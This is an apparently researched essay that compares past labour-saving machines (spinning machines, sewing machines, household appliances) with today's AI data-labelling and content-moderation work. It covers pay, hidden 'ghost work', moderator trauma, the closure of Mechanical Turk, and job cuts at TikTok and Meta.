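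Many sharecroppers lost their homes along with their work, since they lived on the landowner's property. More than four million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, though the machine was only one reason. Economists disagree about how many pickers it pushed out, because others had already left for better-paid work in the cities. Their leaving caused a labour shortage that encouraged planters to buy machines. Some of those who stayed found a few weeks of work each summer weeding cotton by hand, until herbicides replaced most of that work too.

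## Machine spinning, sewing machines and hand work at home

Much of the cotton that enslaved Americans picked went to Lancashire, in north-west England. To make cloth, spinners twisted the fibre into yarn and weavers interlaced the yarn on a loom. Inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, about fifty years before power looms came into wide use. In between, factories made the yarn and people still wove it by hand, mostly at home. These weavers were legally free, so their history shows how a labour-saving machine can affect the next step of production where employers cannot own their workers.

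### More weavers, then lower pay

In the early eighteenth century, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, a machine called the spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and a power-assisted version cut it to 300 around 1795. With cheap yarn, manufacturers could sell far more cloth if they found enough people to weave it.

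Manufacturers supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. By the early nineteenth century weavers earned two or three times as much because manufacturers had to compete for skilled weavers, as the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) shows in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. He estimates that the number of handloom weavers peaked at close to a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820.

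Allen's earnings estimates draw partly on figures that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce Wood's series for cotton, in which 240 old pence make a pound:

| | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | almost none | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 99 pence |
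| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 75 pence |

The number of handloom weavers then fell to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

Handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while the trade was still growing and factories employed few weavers. Competition from power looms can therefore explain only a small part of the early fall. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers, including former spinners, kept joining. As rates dropped, weavers also worked longer, reputedly going from four days a week in the best years to six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s. The extra cloth probably pushed rates down further.

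Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week from weaving in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the amount left for food, clothing and everything else fell from about 47 shillings to less than 8.

Many weavers kept working at home even after factory workers began to earn more. They could choose their hours and work beside their children, and many saw factory work as a loss of independence. They also had few other options, because the mills hired mainly women and children and did not expand quickly until the 1820s. Weavers could not legally bargain together, and when about 10,000 of them went on strike in 1813, the authorities jailed the organisers.

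### Did high pay or low pay bring the power loom?

Allen argues that the weavers' high earnings contributed to their downfall by making it worthwhile to develop a machine that was still quite poor. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good handloom weaver managed 65.

The slower machine could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women at lower pay. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, which let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. In a 13-hour day, they could produce nearly 50% more than a handloom weaver did in the nine and a half hours Allen assumes.

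Allen then modelled the profits of a mill with 100 power looms. At the cloth prices of 1800–14, the mill earned an acceptable return once its looms reached 36 to 38 crossings a minute, close to what Horrocks had achieved. If handloom weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, their cloth would have been cheaper, and the power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for so much development without earning something from the earlier models.

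He finds support in the north of Ireland, where wages were much lower. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but Irish manufacturers still used handloom weavers in the 1840s. After famine and emigration reduced the workforce, wages rose and power looms spread.

An earlier historian, William Cunningham, took almost the opposite view. In *The Industrial Revolution*, he pointed out that the weavers were already in distress in 1813, when there were few power looms. He thought their low pay delayed the adoption of power looms, because manufacturers had little to gain from replacing such cheap labor. He also quoted an investigator named Hickson, who visited a factory with 620 power looms and was surprised to hear that handlooms were almost as numerous as ever. Hickson's report appeared in 1840, and Wood's figures show a large fall by then, so Hickson's informants were probably wrong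 about the total.

Allen and Cunningham both assume that machines are more attractive when labour is expensive, and much of their disagreement disappears if each is right about a different period. High pay around 1800 plausibly encouraged Horrocks to develop his loom. Pay then fell, which helps to explain why Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. The machines kept improving, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000. Low pay can keep people in a job that a machine could do, but only until the machine costs less than they do.

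### The spinners who lost their work

The growth in weaving looks less impressive when the count includes hand spinners. Almost all of them were women and children, and they spun wool and flax as well as cotton, usually at home for a merchant. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, cite Craig Muldrew's estimate that more than a million people did this work by 1750, often earning over a third of a poor family's income. Schneider (2024), in *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, puts the figure at up to 8 per cent of the population around 1770, which would be roughly 650,000 people.

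By Wood's figures, the British cotton industry employed about 366,000 people in 1820, including factory workers, far fewer than had once spun by hand, even on the lower estimate. The comparison is rough because many spinners worked part-time and the cotton figures leave out wool and linen weavers, but it gives little reason to think that the new jobs made up for the lost ones.

Many of the new jobs were also far from the women who had lost work. Cotton weaving centred on Lancashire, while women had spun in villages across the country. In the early 1830s the Poor Law commissioners asked parishes about work for women. Schneider's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* reports that 1,563 parishes replied, of which 34 per cent reported little or irregular work and 14 per cent reported none. Several mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

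Hand spinning had itself been low-paid work that few people noticed. Humphries and Schneider collected about 2,500 records of spinners' pay and found that spinners earned less than women in other casual jobs. Merchants who needed more yarn seldom had to raise their rates, since they could send wool to more distant villages or to workhouses. One Essex clothier, Thomas Griggs, used about 400 spinners in 22 parishes. Isolated women who depended on one merchant had little power to ask for more.

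These records also count against Allen's similar argument that a boom in spinners' pay led to spinning machines. He put their earnings at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s. Humphries and Schneider found that pay rose by only about 0.3 per cent a year, and in their later reply to Allen they note that he has since dropped the 12-pence figure. His evidence for weavers is stronger, because reports from the time and calculations from cloth prices both show high earnings.

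### The sewing machine

Cheap cloth in turn increased the demand for sewing. In the United States, clothing firms began to produce ready-made shirts and suits for city workers and gave much of the stitching to seamstresses at home. The seamstresses collected pieces that a tailor's shop had cut, sewed them together and returned the garments for payment. Many were widows or had husbands who could not work, and they needed to stay near their children.

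In the 1820s a seamstress could make six to nine shirts a week at about 12.5 cents each, earning 75 cents to $1.13. By 1853 employers had simplified and divided up the work, and a New York seamstress might make three shirts a day at 5 cents each. In a full six-day week she would have earned 90 cents, which was within the earlier range, but for at least twice as many shirts. Baron and Klepp give these figures in *If I Didn't Have My Sewing Machine* and add that unemployment reduced the 1853 average to 50 cents a week. Hardly any seamstresses had a sewing machine at the time, so piece rates could fall as output rose even without one.

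Elias Howe patented a sewing machine in 1846, and Singer's 1851 model added a foot treadle that left both hands free. By the late 1850s one machine could do the work of about six hand sewers. Early machines cost around $300, when an average family earned about $500 a year, so most of the first buyers were clothing manufacturers and tailors' shops. The price fell to $64 by 1870, and Singer let customers pay $5 down and $3 to $5 a month. Many middle-class families bought one to make their own clothes.

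People who sewed for a living often had little choice about using machines, because contractors began to insist on machine stitching and preferred workers who owned a machine. One tailor remembered that in the mid-1850s his employers told him and his colleagues to buy one. Those who couldn't afford it paid other tailors a few cents to do the stitching. In 1869 contract shops in Boston charged women $1 a week to use the shops' machines. Workers thus paid for equipment that raised their employers' output.

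At first, sewing machine operators in factories earned four or five times as much as hand sewers. Baron and Klepp attribute this mainly to the operators' other job options, since most were young, unmarried women who could also work in shoe or box factories. As sewing machines became cheaper in the late 1870s, women at home could produce clothes almost as well as a factory. More of them competed for the same work, and by the late 1880s piece rates and daily earnings had fallen.

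The number of people making women's clothing for manufacturers still rose from 5,739 in 1860 to 25,192 in 1880. But custom dressmakers' daily pay fell from $1.33 in the early 1850s to 87 cents in the 1870s. Even with sewing machines, people continued to baste garments (hold the pieces together with loose stitches) and finish them by hand well into the twentieth century.

Subcontracting kept most of these workers out of sight. A clothing firm cut the cloth and gave it in bundles to a contractor. The contractor, or sometimes a subcontractor, gave it to people working in a small workshop or at home. Each middleman took a share of the price. In 1860 the New York firm Brooks Brothers had 70 workers on its premises and 2,000 to 3,000 elsewhere. The MERL, a museum of rural life, explains that in Britain these middlemen were called "sweaters", which is where the word "sweatshop" comes from.

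Baron and Klepp do not think the sewing machine created this system. Standard sizes, divided tasks and a large supply of poor women all existed before it. The cheap machine helped the system spread by making it profitable to do more of the work in people's homes.

### Britain sets minimum rates

Low-paid home work became a public scandal in Britain in 1906, when the *Daily News* held an exhibition in London where 45 homeworkers demonstrated their trades. Nearly 30,000 people came in six weeks. They learned that the workers earned no more than a penny an hour on average, and that expensive goods also depended on their work. For instance, well-paid seamstresses might sew a dress in an airy workroom while someone in a slum attached its buttons to cards.

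Blackburn's *Princesses and Sweated-Wage Slaves Go Well Together* shows why middlemen were a poor explanation for low pay, although reformers had often blamed them and many reformers had singled out Jewish middlemen. Some of the worst-paid workers, such as those who made shirts and matchboxes, usually got their work directly from a wholesaler. Subcontracting was also common in shipbuilding and engineering, where such low pay was rare. Subcontracting can better explain why the workers were hidden from customers than why they earned so little.

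In 1909 Parliament passed the Trade Boards Act, which set up boards to fix minimum rates of pay in four trades: ready-made tailoring, paper-box making, machine-made lace and chainmaking. It covered men and women working at home and in factories. In chainmaking, the first minimum for women was 2.5 pence an hour, about double what many had earned. The women went on strike for ten weeks in 1910 to make employers pay it.

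The Act was a small measure that covered fewer than 250,000 workers, and its boards could set only rates they thought the trade could afford. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge, acknowledged that about a third of British workers would count as sweated if the term meant earning less than £1 a week. Parliament added five more trades in 1913 but did not introduce a national minimum wage until 1999.

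Some supporters of a minimum wage also wanted less home work. The social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb expected higher pay to make home work unprofitable and move production into large factories, which inspectors and unions could reach more easily. On this view, some homeworkers would lose their jobs because of the law meant to protect them.

### Housework

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan made a related argument about unpaid work in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Stoves, running water and other household technology removed many chores that men and children had done, such as chopping wood and carrying water, but left cooking, cleaning and laundry to women. Washing machines made each load easier, but families washed clothes more often and began doing laundry at home that they had once sent out. Baron and Klepp describe the same effect with sewing machines, which women used to make clothes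 with more tucks and ruffles. American surveys suggest that full-time housewives spent slightly more than 50 hours a week on housework in both the 1920s and the 1960s. Rising standards only partly explain these steady hours, because smaller households and fewer servants also changed each woman's workload.

| | Weaving | Sewing | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step automated | Spinning | Weaving, then much of the stitching | Heating, carrying water, scrubbing clothes |
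| Step left to people | Weaving by hand | Running the machine, basting, finishing | Cooking, cleaning, sorting and ironing |
| Pay | High around 1800, very low by the 1830s | Low, especially at home | None |
| Duration | About 1780 to 1850 | From the 1820s into the twentieth century | Hours stayed high until at least the 1960s |
| What ended it | Power looms | It never fully ended, though minimum rates raised some pay | It never ended, but hours fell as more women took paid jobs |

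## The view that automation keeps creating hidden, low-paid work

According to the last-mile argument, AI will keep creating work for people, because companies that automate one task soon attempt a harder one and need people again. Handloom weaving, by contrast, ended because power looms took over the step that spinning machines had left to people. Gray and Suri (2019), an anthropologist and a computer scientist who both worked at Microsoft, made the argument in *Ghost Work*. Ghost work is their name for small online tasks that people complete but customers assume are automatic.

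The book draws on a five-year study of workers in India and the United States, with more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. It covers four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and a similar one that Microsoft built for its own use.

### The last mile

Gray and Suri use "the last mile" to mean the gap between what a computer can do and what a person can do. Engineers automate a task and find cases that the software gets wrong. The company pays people to handle those cases, and their answers become training data. Once the software can handle the cases, the company no longer needs people for that task, but by then the engineers want the software to do something else. Gray and Suri therefore expect a series of temporary jobs with no clear end.

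One of their examples comes from Uber, which in 2016 began asking drivers for selfies to check against their ID photos. If a driver has shaved off his beard, the software may not recognise him. It suspends his account and sends both photos to someone like Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad, who must compare them before a timer runs out. If she is too slow, or a reviewer rejects her answer, she earns nothing. About one in 100 American pickups needed such a check, or 13,000 a day. Uber could hardly have paid people to compare photos for all 1.3 million daily pickups. By handling most of them, the software made it possible to pay people to check the rest.

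These jobs are often insecure, which Gray and Suri attribute to software that can post a task, find someone to do it, check the answer and pay for it without a manager. During the 2012 presidential campaign, for example, Twitter needed people to work out within minutes why a hashtag about "binders full of women" was suddenly popular. A company has little reason to hire an employee for a need that may last less than a day.

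Joan, who reviewed images on Mechanical Turk from her home in Houston, made about $40 in a ten-hour day. Kala, an electrical engineering graduate in Bangalore, seldom found more than 15 hours of work a week. Gray and Suri don't consider such work bad in itself, and many of the people they met wanted to choose their own hours. Gray told the Council on Foreign Relations that "ghost work" describes the working conditions, not the tasks.

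### Preparing AI, checking it and standing in for it

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) argue in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* that people have three functions in AI production and that none is likely to disappear. If people were needed only to train a system, their work might end once the system was good enough. They studied the French market in 2017 and 2018, using 908 questionnaires from workers on one platform, follow-up interviews, and the marketing material of companies that sell data work.

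Preparation means producing and annotating training data. Some French workers recorded themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways. Others circled the tomatoes in photographs of salads, and one of them did not know what the task was for.

Verification means checking the output of a system already in use. One woman spent six months listening to short recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant, comparing each recording with the assistant's transcript and correcting the mistakes. The users did not know that anyone was listening.

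Impersonation means people doing work that customers believe software is doing. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had any software. Their later program got about 80 per cent of requests right, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply. A former intern at a travel start-up described a more deceptive case, in which the company advertised automated recommendations but sent all the work to people in Madagascar.

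Tubaro and colleagues expect data preparation to continue because models need new data as the world changes, and they expect the work of checking AI outputs to grow as companies sell more AI products. Impersonation, in which people do work presented as automated, can last as long as people are cheaper than software. Cunningham made a similar point about handloom weavers, whose low pay gave manufacturers little reason to buy power looms.

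Better tools have also created more demanding tasks. Once software could tell a dog from another animal, developers of self-driving cars and medical systems wanted pixel-level outlines of every object. These outlines cost a few dollars an image, compared with less than ten cents for drawing boxes around objects.

### How much must volume grow?

New tasks can keep appearing while the total amount of human work falls. For any one task, the amount depends on two numbers:

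human work = volume × share not automated

If software improves from handling 90 per cent of cases to 99 per cent, the share left to people falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Human work then grows only if the total number of cases rises more than tenfold.

Content moderation suits this test because filters often pass doubtful cases to people. A typical filter scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with very low scores, and has moderators review the rest. If a platform receives a million posts a day and automates 90 per cent of decisions, people review 100,000 posts, which takes 556 hours at 20 seconds each. At 99 per cent, they review 10,000 posts, which takes 56 hours.

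The remaining cases are probably harder, though. If each takes a minute instead of 20 seconds, people work 167 hours, and volume has to grow only a little more than threefold to make up the difference. A fuller formula would also multiply by the time per case.

Even so, volume would have to grow quickly. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* cites a British report that harmful content rose 31 per cent between 2022 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take eight and a half years.

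TikTok publishes enough figures for a rough test. The first row below comes from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and the second from Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

| Worldwide | Videos removed | Removed through automation | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 23 million |
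| April to June 2026 | 188 million | more than 97% | less than 6 million |

If TikTok counted automation the same way in both periods, the number of removals left to people fell by about three quarters in six months. Volume rose by 7 per cent, but it would have had to more than quadruple to keep that number steady.

Removals are an imperfect measure of moderators' work, because people also review posts that they leave up. But the number of moderators has fallen too. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. Some of this work may have moved rather than disappeared. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta cut hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain while transferring some of the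 work elsewhere.

Meta planned an even faster change. In June 2026 it said that AI handled half of its content review and that it wanted to raise that share to 90 per cent by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The volume of content to review would have to grow fivefold in about six months to leave people with the same amount of work. Meta also expected to rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its own workforce, according to RTÉ, so outsourced moderators stood to lose the most.

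Automated moderation creates some work by making mistakes. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8 per cent of them automatically, and 97.6 per cent of the automated decisions were correct. If the rest were wrong, the software made about 2.5 million mistakes in six months.

But a mistake creates a job only if the company pays someone to correct it. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees described teams with as little as half their former staff and said users had more trouble getting wrong decisions reversed. Meta replied that its newest systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations.

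Cheaper moderation also may not raise the volume of posts much. Cheaper spinning created work for weavers by lowering the price of cloth, but most people already use social media for free, so cheaper moderation gives them no reason to post more. Automation probably had its largest effect on volume earlier, when filters made it practical to run platforms with billions of users. Moderation could therefore have grown from almost nothing into a large occupation in those years and still shrink now.

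Gray and Suri could accept all of this, since they expect people to spend fewer hours on any single task as software learns to do it. Their argument holds only if new tasks elsewhere replace the lost hours, and only figures for the whole industry could show whether they do.

### Pay and waiting time

Recent evidence about working conditions is easier to find than evidence about total hours. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

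The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. The median is low mostly because of part-time employees, who earned $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors both earned about $21.

Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.76 an hour once that time is counted. More than half had taken unpaid tests to qualify for work, and 31 per cent had been suspended, usually without pay.

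The organisers tested the survey on union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The survey does show that low pay and unpaid waiting are not confined to poorer countries.

The news agency AFP investigated working conditions in several countries in 2025. For *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas interviewed Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator who outlined the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs and said he received no psychological support. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, worked for five platforms and earned 5 to 25 US cents a task. She said one platform still owed her about $900 for three months' work.

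Rojas also reported that Remotasks paid about one cent for some tasks that could take several hours. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, said its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. These statements can't both be true of the same tasks. Scale also said it warns people about disturbing material, lets them stop at any time and provides a support hotline. Kenyan workers accused Remotasks of cutting off their access in March 2024 without paying them. The company said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed work.

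Anthropic told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, slightly more than the median in the American survey. OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair pay and safety for its subcontractors, and Google said employment conditions were its vendor's responsibility.

AFP's report is based on individual accounts, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. It is also not fully independent of the French research, because Casilli helped Rojas find sources and gave her some initial theoretical ideas.

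### Harm to content moderators

Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Much of what they see is harmless spam. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the rest can include child abuse, rape, terrorism and self-harm.

Filters can spare people some of this material, but they work poorly on new kinds. One French worker in Tubaro and colleagues' study watched terrorist videos for 30 hours a week after the attacks of 2015 and 2016, because people had to label the new videos before software could learn to recognise them. The worker described finding ways not to be affected, but others have not managed to.

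*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), by the Barcelona psychiatrists Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in connection with a lawsuit against Meta. These cases make the risk hard to dismiss, but they don't show how many moderators become ill, because neither the patient nor the people suing were chosen at random.

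Insecure contracts can make the harm worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who test AI models for harmful behaviour, cites earlier research on content moderators, including the case of one who lacked adequate health insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. In one study it cites, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The services may still have helped, since the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to use them.

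Of the American data workers surveyed in 2025, 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support. Only 1 per cent had a limit on the time they spent with disturbing material. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that refusing such tasks might mean having no work.

### Why companies might keep workers hidden

Tubaro and colleagues think companies have the strongest reason to hide human work when they promise full automation. A start-up that admits to using workers in Madagascar may look like an ordinary outsourcing firm to its investors. Building the real system is also expensive because it requires powerful computers, skilled engineers and good data. Secrecy lets a company raise money for AI while paying for cheaper human work.

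Data companies' marketing is consistent with this explanation. Tubaro and colleagues found that the companies openly advertised human annotation to AI developers, who know they need it. The companies also sold some checking services, but were much quieter about people who stood in for software. Checking could also embarrass clients, whose customers might object to strangers hearing their conversations.

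Secrecy can also isolate workers. Fuentes could not name the platform that she said owed her money, because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Workers who can't discuss a project have trouble comparing pay or warning each other about a bad client. They may also have trouble leaving. One American rater complained that she could not describe her experience on her résumé. If talking to colleagues reduces distress, moderators who have to keep quiet lose that relief too.

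Companies may not have adopted secrecy for these reasons. People in the industry told Dzieza that companies also want to protect their designs from competitors. Some companies are open about using people. Amazon named Mechanical Turk after a fake chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". A confidentiality rule can weaken workers' position even if a company introduced it only to protect a product.

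### Did automation cause the work, and will it last?

Most of the evidence for this view comes from people who do data work now. Their answers can show what the job pays and how it affects them, but not whether automation created it. A survey of handloom weavers in 1820 would have found many badly paid people but no sign that the trade would almost vanish within forty years. It would also have missed the hand spinners who had already lost their work, just as a survey of current moderators misses those TikTok has dismissed.

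To show that automation was the cause, researchers would need to compare the amount of human work with the amount companies would have needed without automation. Neither Gray and Suri nor Tubaro and colleagues make this comparison. In the American survey, the median worker had been with their employer for only one year, which could mean that the industry was growing, projects were short or people quit quickly.

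Gray and Suri would reply that they predict short projects. Workers finish training one system and move to the next, so the end of a particular job is little evidence about the future of the work as a whole. Tubaro and colleagues also base their forecast on how machine learning works, and use interviews mainly to learn what work people do in it. A model trained on last year's slang will make errors on this year's, regardless of who answers the survey. Their forecast assumes that AI continues to depend on learning from data and that investors keep funding it.

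This view is a good reply to the claim that data work must end as soon as AI matures, but a much weaker argument that the work will grow. Gray and Suri write that the wish to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans", but ten new tasks that each employ a dozen people would not replace the jobs lost from one that employed thousands. To predict growth, they would have to estimate how many people the new tasks will employ and how long software will take to learn them.

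The reply also depends on people doing the checking. AI systems will need checks for as long as anyone uses them, but other AI systems might do some of that work. An AI trainer in Texas told the union's researchers about rating a model's attempts to rate other AI tasks.

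## The view that AI will take over this work

The main reason to think that data work is a passing phase is that annotators produce the labels engineers need to automate labeling. People label a dataset, engineers use it to train a model, and the model does much of the next round. Handloom weavers were also replaced by machines, but their cloth did not help anyone build the power loom.

Meta trained its content moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions on user appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeals contain many of the disputed cases, so these reviewers supplied examples of the part of their job that was hardest to automate.

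Newer models also need fewer labels. Older software usually needed a new set for every task, whereas a large language model can often work from written instructions and a few examples. A company that gave such a model Dzieza's 43 pages of clothing rules could change a rule by editing the text. This weakens the last-mile argument, which assumes that companies need people to produce new training data whenever they attempt something harder.

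Checking the model can also take little human work. Suppose a model labels images with about 95 per cent accuracy. To measure that figure to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs people to check about 1,800 randomly chosen images, whether the model has labelled a hundred thousand or a hundred million. In the earlier worked example, higher sales created more work at step B, but the number of spot checks does not have to grow with sales. Spot checks let the company estimate how often the model is wrong but not find every wrong label, so they are not enough where each mistake harms someone, as when a platform wrongly deletes a person's account.

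### Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own shop, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). After it launched in 2005, customers paid workers, often a few cents per task, to do small jobs such as labelling images, transcribing recordings and answering surveys. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but the company has not said how many were still active at the end.

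Krista Pawloski, who wrote In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, started working on MTurk in 2008 while on maternity leave. Her first job was tagging photographs with keywords, such as "sky" and "daylight" for a cloud. Later she said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, and looked for brick kilns in satellite images to help trace child labour. She and her colleagues also saw hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, while training YouTube's moderation software.

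Requesters could reject finished work and pay nothing for it. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage. In 2008, two student researchers built Turkopticon, a website where workers could rate requesters and warn each other about bad ones. It grew into a worker-led organisation with more than half a million reviews, and in recent years it has helped over 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions.

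On 30 July 2026, Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk and told existing users that the change would not affect them. Less than four weeks later, it announced that the platform would close on 30 September. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that only a fraction of users saw the notice on their screens, and that most of the workers its contributor encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in two other services through which customers order labels and human checks (Amazon, 2026).

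### Why Amazon closed it

Amazon's only explanation for closing Mechanical Turk was that it had made the decision after an assessment. AI is an obvious possible reason. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that models can now do some of the simple jobs that the platform sold.

The testimony about competition is more direct. Pawloski says that Amazon had neglected Mechanical Turk for years while rivals such as Outlier, Mercor and Prolific took its business. She says work on the platform peaked around 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. If she is right, the decline may well have begun before chatbots could have taken much of the work. She was well placed to see workers leave, but she was not in a good position to know what Amazon's managers were thinking.

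Workers' own use of AI may have hurt the platform too. Researchers in Switzerland estimated in 2023 that up to 46 per cent of the platform's workers used AI models to do their tasks, and customers have little reason to pay a person to pass on a model's answer. This alone can't explain the timing, because Amazon kept the platform open for another three years.

These causes probably combined, with rivals attracting the more demanding projects and models taking over many of the simple tasks that were left. But Pawloski told CNBC that insurance and travel companies still used the platform and had to find another within weeks, and The Next Web reports that the market for labelled data has grown. The closure is therefore good evidence that selling simple tasks for a few cents became a poor business, but it does little to show that data work as a whole is ending.

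### Accuracy depends on the task

Researchers wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT might be better than Mechanical Turk workers at labelling text. Models have improved greatly since, and it is now more useful to ask which tasks they do better than people.

The test results Meta gave in reply to its critics are averages over many kinds of content. In a narrower test, its systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60 per cent fewer errors, according to a summary on daily.dev. TikTok's moderators describe less impressive software. One of them, quoted in GMX's *TikTok announces major redundancies amid AI content moderation push*, said the software mistook a hand making a gun shape for a gun. It also mistook stains on walls for blood and missed emoji codes users had invented to evade the rules.

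| Task | How models compare with people |
|---|---|
| Enforcing Meta's rules, on average | 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations found |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Over 60% fewer errors, twice as much found |
| Spotting guns and blood in TikTok videos | Frequent false alarms, according to moderators |
| Judging nuance, especially outside English | Too many wrong removals, according to Meta staff |

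Meta's average and its employees' complaints can both be accurate. Suppose 90 per cent of human reviewers' mistakes concern posts in a few major languages. If a model makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes in those languages but 50 per cent more in all the others, it still makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall. People who write in the other languages get worse moderation, and they are also the users human reviewers would help most.

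For some tasks it is hard to say what accuracy means. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test models that grade text. Researchers usually check whether the model's scores agree with people's, but people often receive vague instructions and interpret them differently. In one popular test of summaries, the original annotators compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later researchers gave models different scales and definitions of fluency, and one set of instructions used "disfluency", the name of a speech problem, to mean badly written text.

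Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models fail to distinguish fluency from relevance, and that models' agreement with people can look artificially high when those people are unsure. Their argument counts against claims that models have matched human judgement, but also against treating crowd workers' answers as the standard. A developer who concludes that cheap human labels were never very reliable may buy fewer of them.

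### How fast models get cheaper

The cost of AI is falling fast enough to matter even where people are still cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

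Suppose a model can already do a labelling task but costs ten times as much per label as an annotator. If its cost falls 13-fold a year, it becomes cheaper than the annotator after 11 months. Halving the annotator's pay would delay this by only about three months. Low pay helped keep handloom weavers in work for decades, but it gives annotators much less protection.

The estimate of 11 months depends on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the model in the example needs 18 months to catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two different mathematics tests, and at 3.2-fold the model needs two years. None of these figures comes from annotation, where costs may fall at a different rate.

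Human checking also limits the savings. If a person charges 5 cents a label and a company has people recheck one label in ten, checking adds an average of half a cent per label, even if the model is free. The company can't cut its costs by more than 90% unless it checks less. As models get cheaper, companies will therefore have more reason to cut the checkers' jobs as well.

### Moderators' jobs at TikTok and Meta

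In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut its moderation teams in London. The Irish Times (2025) reported that some of the work would move to other European offices and that TikTok did not expect the change to affect Ireland. On 1 July 2026 the company put 667 Irish jobs at risk, as Israel reports. It also planned to create 320 jobs, so about 300 people would leave overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

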